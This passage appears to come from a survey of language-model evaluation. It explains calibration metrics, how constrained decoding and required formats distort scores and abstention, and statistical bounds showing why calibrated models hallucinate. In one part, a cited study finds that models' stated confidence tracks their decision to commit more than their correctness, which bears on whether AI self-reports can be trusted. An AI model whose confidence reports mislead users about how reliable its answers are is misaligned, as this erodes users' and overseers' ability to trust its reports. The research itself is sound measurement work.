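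For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% add 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, and the two wrong answers at 30% add 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. At 70%, the two right answers add 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, and the two wrong answers add 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. The total is 1.38, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.138.

AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs, and the other four are ties at 70%. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (20 + 2)/24 = 0.92.

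Now suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but always states 60% confidence, its average accuracy.

| Model | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied confidence | 0.18 | 0.138 | 0.92 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Varied, relabelled as 100%, 50% and 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The second model has a perfect ECE but no discrimination. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a simulation with an average accuracy of 50%, where a constant confidence of 50% scored 0 on ECE, 0.25 on Brier and 0.50 on AUROC.

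The last row of the table shows that an evaluator can repair poor calibration by relabelling the model's confidence scores. The Brier score falls only to 0.10, because the model gave the same confidence to two right and two wrong answers, and no relabelling can separate them. Relabelling can also fail when conditions change. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) fitted a correction to one model's confidence on clear photographs of food. The correction cut the ECE on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on very dark ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

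A high AUROC does not prove that a model can check its own answers. Xia and colleagues also simulated confidence scores that depended only on how hard the question was, and these had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such scores can help decide which questions to pass to a person, but they cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

### What goes wrong with ECE

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. In the ten-answer example, two bins split at 50% would put the 90% and 70% answers together. Their average confidence is 80%, and six of the eight are right (75%), so the gap is 0.05. The ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, because underconfidence at 90% cancels some of the overconfidence at 70%.

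Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer answers each, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin at 80% confidence, eight will be right on average, but the actual number will often be seven or nine, and the expected gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it would be about 0.01. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these chance errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

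In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers and 15 bins, and ECE regularly showed a large error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ from model to model, so it may also distort comparisons. Roelofs and colleagues recommend using bins that hold equal numbers of answers, and either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

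A tiny change in confidence can change ECE greatly. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident has an ECE of 0. If its confidence moves to 50.1% on the right answers and 49.9% on the wrong ones, and a bin boundary lies at 50%, its ECE jumps to 0.499.

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) introduced in *Smooth ECE*, replaces the bins with weighted averages. At each level of confidence, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving more weight to answers with similar confidence. A fixed rule sets how far this smoothing extends, so evaluators have no bins to choose and a small change in confidence no longer makes the score jump. (A different measure has almost the same name, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns.)

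Smoothing adds no information about discrimination. A model that always states its average accuracy still has a calibration error of 0. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, which measures how informative the confidences are. SmoothECE diagrams do not show sharpness.

### The confound with accuracy

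Suppose a small model is right 50% of the time and a larger one 85%, and both always state 90% confidence. The ECE is 0.40 for the small model and 0.05 for the larger one, and the Brier score also improves, from 0.41 to 0.13. But both models have an AUROC of 0.5, because each gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

Ferdous recorded a real case of this in reverse. The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model, stayed between 87% and 90% under every condition. Its accuracy was 99% on clear photographs but 22% on very dark ones, where its average confidence was still 87%, so its ECE there was 0.65. Nearly all of the increase in ECE came from the fall in accuracy.

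The same model's token probabilities were much more informative than its stated confidence, except on dark photographs. On photographs that had lost most of their resolution, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. However, with about 100 photographs per condition and 92% accuracy, that comparison depends on roughly eight wrong answers.

The confound affects ordinary comparisons too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared pairs of models on five datasets. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the larger its apparent lead in calibration tended to be (a correlation of −0.67 between the differences in accuracy and in ECE). *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar link among reasoning models and gives the same explanation. Part of the link is unavoidable, because a model that is right 95%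 of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points on average.

Yang and colleagues propose three comparisons that control for accuracy:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which typically left 78% of the questions.
- Reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In the example above, each right answer would count 0.59 times and each wrong one 3.33 times. The larger model's ECE would then be 0.40, the same as the small model's.
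- Have both models rate the same pool of answers.

The first two can also mislead because they select or weight answers by whether they were right. Suppose one model is always 85% confident and right 85% of the time, and another is always 50% confident and right 50% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 50% accuracy, the first model would have an ECE of 0.35 and look badly overconfident.

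Having every model rate the same pool of answers avoids this problem, because two models that always state 90% get the same score, however accurate their own answers are. In Yang and colleagues' data, this comparison weakened the link between calibration and accuracy less than the other two did, perhaps because more accurate models are better at judging answers. Rating a shared pool also measures a slightly different skill, since each model rates answers it did not give, and a model may favour its own.

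AUROC is a useful addition to ECE because a model that gives every answer the same confidence always scores 0.5. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that AUROC still depends partly on the task. Adding very easy questions, which a model answers correctly and with high confidence, raises AUROC without any change in the model. A fair comparison between model sizes should therefore use the same questions and report accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE.

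Psychologists use measures such as the M-ratio to adjust discrimination for performance on the task, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes their use with language models. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) objects that the M-ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, which open questions do not offer. Cacioli instead calculates what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known. That share is 59% for the ten answers above, and it would be zero if the model gave every answer the same confidence.

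On trivia questions, the most accurate of the four models Cacioli tested had the least informative token probabilities (15%, against 30% for the least accurate). The ranking of the models changed after Cacioli corrected the automatic grader, which had rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. A faulty grader can therefore distort comparisons of confidence as well as accuracy.

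### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

All these scores treat a model's stated confidence as an estimate of its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested that assumption. Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence, usually on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompts at this stage did not mention abstaining. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

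Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for whether the answer was right and one for whether the model later committed to it. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average. The difference was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, and it remained when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the abstention prompt. With token probabilities in place of confidence ratings, the average difference was close to zero.

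Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge its answers. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). When the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could predict was removed instead, the remainder still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69.

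This test depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. They seem to be a weaker measure in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it had answered, before it saw the question about abstaining. A probe predicting whether the model would abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one predicting whether its answer was correct reached only 0.66. Kumaran then shifted the activations along a pattern linked to stated confidence but not to token probability. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, which suggests that the pattern helps to produce the decision.

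These results leave open whether stated confidence is belief. A model that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one would both state high confidence in it and commit to it, and Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. But stated numbers and token probabilities are not interchangeable, so a calibration score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluator used. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward cautious or confident behaviour without tying it closely to correctness, although the experiments did not test this.

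## How restrictions on the form of an answer change the result

Most tests restrict answers to a certain form, such as a single letter, a whole number, at most 200 words, or a data format that software can read. These output constraints make answers easier to score, but they can also change which answer a model gives and how confident it looks.

Evaluators restrict the form of an answer in three main ways. They can state the required form in the prompt, though the model may not follow it. They can offer a closed list of options and give no credit for anything else. Or they can use constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required form. Many tests combine these methods, for example by listing four options in the prompt and blocking every token except A, B, C and D.

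### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds a check before the model picks each token. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a checker looks at the text so far and blocks each token that would leave no valid way to finish. The software sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero and divides the others by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again:

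new probability = old probability / Z

The model then picks from the remaining tokens, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose each answer is one token, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "I don't know", 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. If the software allows only A and B, it divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which raises A to 0.6 and B to 0.4. The model's most likely response was to abstain, but the new probabilities suggest more than 50% confidence in A.

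The result would be the same if the model had given 0.98 to "I don't know", 0.012 to A and 0.008 to B, because it depends only on the ratio between A and B. The figure of 0.6 correctly measures only how likely the model is to say A if it must say A or B. An evaluator who wants the model's confidence in A has to record the probabilities before the software blocks anything.

The software checks one token at a time, which causes another distortion in longer answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The format allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, so only 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. If the model assigns all 32 the same probability, each valid string should end up with a probability of 1/17.

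| String | Before blocking | Correct share among valid strings | Blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 others that start with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both first digits are allowed, so the model picks 0 half the time, and the software then forces it to write 00000. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the model choosing a beginning before the software rules out most of its endings. Avoiding the distortion would require the probability that each beginning leads to a valid ending, which the model's next-token probabilities don't provide.

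Blocking did not make any valid string in the table less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the software divides each of those by a Z of at most 1. Enforcing a format therefore cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the format permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. The first condition fails if a question is unanswerable and the list of permitted answers omits "I don't know", and the second can fail if the format also applies to the reasoning.

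### Do required formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large losses in accuracy when some of the five models it tested answered in formats such as JSON, which arranges an answer into named fields, instead of ordinary text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in ordinary text and 49% in JSON with specified fields. LLaMA 3 8B fell from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. On classification tasks, where the format limits the possible answers, JSON often did as well as ordinary text or better.

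Worse reasoning does not explain all of this. Tam and colleagues found that software could not read 60% of Claude's JSON answers on GSM8K. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells structured-output software, Kurt blamed the prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With rewritten prompts, LLaMA 3 8B did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects). *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reported similar results for that model but not for GPT-4o-mini. On shuffled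 objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% with an enforced JSON format. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93% and 66%.

Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes both the prompt and the decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by testing the same formatting request with and without enforcement, using four formats and three reasoning tests. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, which suggests that the models shortened their reasoning. The models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and then formatted the answer in a second step.

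Researchers have not settled how much of the loss comes from requesting a format and how much from enforcing it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the loss to the decoder instead of the request. Lee and colleagues also found one severe loss from enforcement. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format, because the model filled the answer field with promises to solve the problem. It lost nothing when the software enforced JSON.

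Two model families allow a comparison by size. The table gives Lee and colleagues' averages over the three tests and four formats.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when format requested | Change when format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |

Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 barely reduced the loss. The larger Olmo model lost much less than the smaller one, but it is also a newer version. Among commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average from the request alone. Haiku and nano are the smallest models in their product lines, so training may matter more here than size, although the companies don't publish enough to test this.

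*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict the result for Haiku. On 100 hard mathematics problems, requiring JSON cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 89% to 53%, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. But most of Haiku's loss came from running out of space. The instructions were 1,774 characters long and required many fields, and 49% of Haiku's answers hit the 2,048-token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its accuracy back to 84%. In a separate run with a much simpler JSON format, Haiku scored 90%.

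More space did not help GPT-4o-mini, which fell from 62% to 34% with the long format. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning in models already near their limits. But when Fan later repeated the long-format test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63%, far below its original 93% in that batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service. If the later figures are the accurate ones, the long format hurts Sonnet too, and the contrast between strong and weak models mostly disappears.

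A length limit can greatly change a score even when no special format is required. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same GSM8K problems each time, the model scored 52% with a limit of 256 tokens, 92% with 512 and 93% with 1,024.

### When the format decides which model looks better

Nguyen and colleagues compared unconstrained with constrained decoding, keeping the prompt and the required format the same. They counted any answer that broke the format as wrong, including valid JSON inside the markers that chatbots put around code. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% in JSON without constraints and 87% with them. The constraints can hardly have improved its mathematics that much, so the 0% was almost entirely due to formatting errors.

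This kind of scoring can reverse a comparison between model sizes. On the last-letters task in JSON, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 23% when the software did not enforce the format. With enforcement, the smaller model still scored 84%, but the larger one rose to 87%. An evaluator who saw only the scores without enforcement might have concluded that doubling the model's size made it much worse at a simple task.

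Enforcing format constraints can also shrink a larger model's lead over a smaller one. In a version of GSM8K where the models reasoned freely and put only the final answer in JSON, Qwen3.5-9B led Qwen3.5-2B by 43 points without constraints and by 19 with them. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that well-matched constraints help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

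Some constraints help by supplying part of the answer. On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, LLaMA 3 8B reasoned freely before answering, and enforcing JSON on its final answer left its score at 54%. Also requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71% by correcting answers in which the model had found the right letters but dropped or repeated one when joining them. A model that needs this help will make the same mistakes when the answer's length isn't known in advance.

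### Measuring whether models comply

Other tests measure only whether the model follows the constraint. The best known is IFEval, from 2023. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint, such as length, capital letters and JSON. Short programs check each answer, so evaluators need no human or AI judge.

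Many leading models score above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test whether this skill carries over to new constraints. Its 300 prompts use 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. But they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so some of the drop reflects harder tasks.

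Training can improve compliance without adding parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for meeting constraints that a program could check, none of them from IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, rose from 29% to about 45% on IFBench. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached about 54%, ahead of most leading models of the time. But the trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task itself, and Tülu's score on a general test of chat quality fell.

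The evidence on size is weaker. Pyatkin and colleagues also gave five existing models prompts with up to five constraints each. LLaMA 3 8B met every constraint in 6% of its answers, Yi 34B in 10%, Tülu 3 70B in 15%, Qwen 72B in 26% and Llama 3.1 405B in 21%. Larger models generally did better, but Qwen 72B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. These models differ in training as well as size, and some of the constraints came from IFEval. So size probably helps with unfamiliar constraints, but it is unclear how much, and varied training can outweigh it.

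Compliance with data formats does not rise steadily with model size. On a longer version of the last-letters task, Nguyen and colleagues could parse 99.6% of the free JSON answers from Qwen3.5-2B, 94% from the 4B model, 60% from the 9B model and 82% from the 27B model. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters each matched the required JSON structure 78.6% of the time, while a Qwen model with 0.6 billion did so 92.9% of the time. Enforcing the structure raised all five models in that study to 100%.

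Software that enforces an answer's format can fail when the format is complicated. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six such programs on about 10,000 schemas, which describe the fields an answer must contain. An answer can also fit its schema and still contain false information, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) separately scores whether the output fits the schema and what share of its values exactly match the correct ones. A record with every required field but the wrong date passes the first check and loses credit on the second.

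### Adding an option to abstain

An instruction to abstain can greatly reduce false answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten came with text that contained the answer. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. Without the instruction, the models answered when they should have abstained on 30% to 50% of all 50 questions. With it, the rate fell to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each refused one of the ten answerable questions, but ten is too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

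Hintsanen then gave the models 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text. Without the instruction, none of the models abstained on any question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. Hintsanen counts every abstention as correct here because the models had no evidence in the prompt. But they could probably have answered some of the questions from memory, so this part measures how well they follow the instruction more than how well they judge when to abstain.

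Even when abstention is a listed option, a model may abstain less often than it would in free text. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked small Qwen3 models to choose a software tool for a user's request. For 200 requests, one of ten listed tools was suitable, and for another 200 none was. The prompt always told the models to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Constrained decoding limited their answers to the ten tool names and "None".

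Compared with free answers, the constraint reduced correct abstentions in four of six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. It did not clearly increase them in any. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, correct abstentions fell from 57% to 48%. The loss grew with the share of probability the software blocked, but only once that share exceeded about half. The constraint did help the models pick the right tool when there was one.

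### What a forced choice can say about free answers

A multiple-choice test measures how often a model picks the right answer from the particular alternatives listed. That is useful for tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting messages into folders. It does not measure whether the model could have recalled the answer without seeing it, or whether it would have abstained if allowed to.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its score is:

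score = k + (1 − k)/4

A forced-choice score of 70% then means that the model knows 60% of the answers. If it answered the same questions freely, it could give false answers to anywhere from 0% to 40% of them, depending on how often it abstained when it didn't know the answer.

Guessing also makes models look more alike, because with four options it shrinks any difference in knowledge by a quarter. This may partly explain why a list of options narrowed the larger models' lead in *From Small to Large*. If each question had four options, guessing alone would cut the original 13.4-point lead to about 10 points. The weakest models gain the most from guessing. Lee and colleagues found that SmolLM3-3B scored 23% on four-option science questions when it answered in free text, below the 25% expected from chance. Enforced JSON raised its score to 28%, which they attribute to the narrower set of possible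 outputs rather than better reasoning.

Even the names of the allowed answers can affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". With the same prompt, the model scored 95% when the software allowed only those words and 86% when the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing".

A model can also give the same forced choice on repeated runs but change it when the format of the task changes. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The median agreement between repeated runs was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers kept the labels and definitions but changed details such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. Asking for a confidence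 score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

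## What statistical theory says about unavoidable errors

Some errors would remain even if the tests were flawless and the training text contained no mistakes. During training, a model cannot learn facts that the text leaves out and that follow no pattern, and it can store only a limited number of the facts that the text includes.

### Predicting text and telling the truth

A base model learns to predict text, and a good predictor will sometimes write falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often post such sentences, so a model that matches real text has to produce them about as often as people do. But it has no information about who ate what, so nearly all the ones it makes up will be false.

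Kalai and Vempala call facts like this arbitrary, meaning that no rule or pattern in the training data can settle them. A stranger's birthday is another example. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model can work out that 572 < 120,523 from what it has learned about numbers, even if it has never seen that statement. Kalai and Vempala's result covers only arbitrary facts.

The result also concerns calibrated models, but "calibrated" has a different meaning here than it does for ECE. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability of appearing in real text. This kind of calibration depends on how often people write a statement, not on how often the model's answers are right.

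### The share of facts seen once

How often such a model goes wrong depends on how much the training data left out, which nobody can observe directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The number of items that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size, estimates the chance that the next item will be new.

This works because a new document from the same source is in almost the same position as a document removed at random from the training data. The removed document's fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared nowhere else, and the chance of that is exactly the share of documents whose fact appears once. The chance that a new document contains a new fact is therefore about the same.

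For facts, this share is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Dividing by the number of distinct facts instead can give a very different result. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people mentioned once, and 80 million are about 8 million people mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people appear only once.

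For models that write freely, without a question, Kalai and Vempala proved that with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is a share of all the statements the model generates, and n is the number of training documents. The third term compares the number of possible true statements with the number of plausible false ones. It is usually tiny, because most plausible statements about a subject such as what someone ate for lunch are false. The last term accounts for random variation in the training sample.

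The singleton rate indicates how much is missing from the training data. It does not imply that models get wrong the facts they saw once. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple procedure that memorises every fact in the training data, including the singletons. It makes up random statements at a rate equal to the singleton rate and repeats memorised facts the rest of the time. This procedure is almost perfectly calibrated, and all its errors come from the made-up statements. Because its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate, nobody can prove a much higher floor for calibrated models in general.

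### From writing an answer to judging one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and may abstain. They show that writing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. The argument has four steps, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers and V is the number of valid ones.

1. Set up a yes-or-no test. Half of the items are valid answers from the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random. The task is to tell which are valid.
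2. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts an answer if its probability of writing that answer is above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it.
3. Count the wrong answers it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.
4. Count the valid answers it rejects. If there are many, then much of the real text consists of answers below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same total probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid answers can take up at most V/E of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

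Together these steps give:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's answers above the threshold and the share of real answers above it.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data and the model cannot abstain. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half of the test, so the misjudgment rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The floor on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly its real error rate of 364/365.

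For a whole collection of arbitrary facts, the floor depends on the singleton rate, s. With N training examples, and again with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question now has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". Suppose 20% of the birthday statements are singletons and the model is calibrated, so δ is 0. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E subtracts about half a percentage point. The sampling term depends on the amount of data.

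| Birthday statements in training | Sampling term | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 100,000 statements, the sampling term is 33 percentage points, and there is no longer a floor on the error rate. These percentages are shares of all responses, including abstentions, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model with an error rate close to the floor. With 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

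The lower bound on errors matters only if δ is small, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If a model puts too little probability on the answers above the threshold, raising all those probabilities by the same small factor and lowering the others to compensate would reduce the training loss. Training searches for such changes. Post-training may reward something other than matching real text, so it can make δ large again.

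### What the assumptions leave out

A model that abstains can have an error rate below the theorem's lower bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions it can and otherwise writes "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated. It writes "I don't know" far more often than such answers appear in its training text.

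Adding abstentions to the training text would not be enough, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A calibrated base model learns how often people answer a question with "I don't know", which depends on what those people knew rather than on whether the model can answer correctly.

Web search breaks a different assumption of the proof, which treats the right answers to unseen questions as if someone chose them at random after training. That is valid only if the model has no information about the answers, and a search can supply some. The general inequality still holds for a model with search, but the model's misjudgment rate can be much lower, except on questions whose answers nobody has published.

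Facts that follow from rules have no singleton floor, but a model can still get them wrong if it is badly suited to the rule. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for each and gets at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it trains on.

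Errors such as miscounting letters disappear with a better model, but a singleton floor does not. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Objections and replies

Many writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes this to the transformer, the standard design of language models. It cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no model can learn every computable function, so each must be wrong somewhere. Kalai and colleagues reply that their abstaining program makes no errors because it doesn't answer every question. Their own lower bound on errors does not depend on the transformer.

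*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an obstacle to controlling hallucination would remain even if learning were perfect, because different parts of a model may hold different aspects of the truth. But a proof that errors must occur does not show how common they are. Kalai and Vempala note that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally hallucinate, and that this hardly matters if the probability of hallucinating is small enough.

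Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They kept the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and proved that any model, calibrated or not, will almost certainly write false statements if it writes statements absent from its training data. For example, if there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new statements are false.

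This still allows for the abstaining program, because "I don't know" can appear in the training text. But it shows that miscalibration helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. The framework has no way to check whether a new statement is true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback about truth could reduce hallucination without making a model less inventive.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to the assumption of equal likelihood. They point out that the assumption leaves almost no room for discovery, because a discovery is a true statement that the training data did not contain. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not prove or disprove. If each has a 10% to 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes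 them should make one to nine false proposals for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Models trained on data with more singletons (facts that appear only once) consistently made more discoveries. Removing these facts to reduce hallucination could therefore make a model worse at science.

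Kalai and Vempala had partly anticipated this objection. They also proved a weaker version of the bound that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, and they accept that a model could learn what people with regular habits tend to eat for lunch. They add that real documents contain several related facts, which might bring the hallucination rate below their lower bound.

Experiments support the general relationship better than the exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used 10,000 facts about films to train simple models that predict each word from the one before. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts from the singleton rate, also rose.

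Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. When they fine-tuned language models this way, the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups. The strength of the relationship varied with the type and capacity of the model, so the singleton rate alone cannot predict how often a particular model will hallucinate.

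### How many facts fit in a model

Models are known to invent references to books and articles, but the singleton rate does not explain this well. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference.

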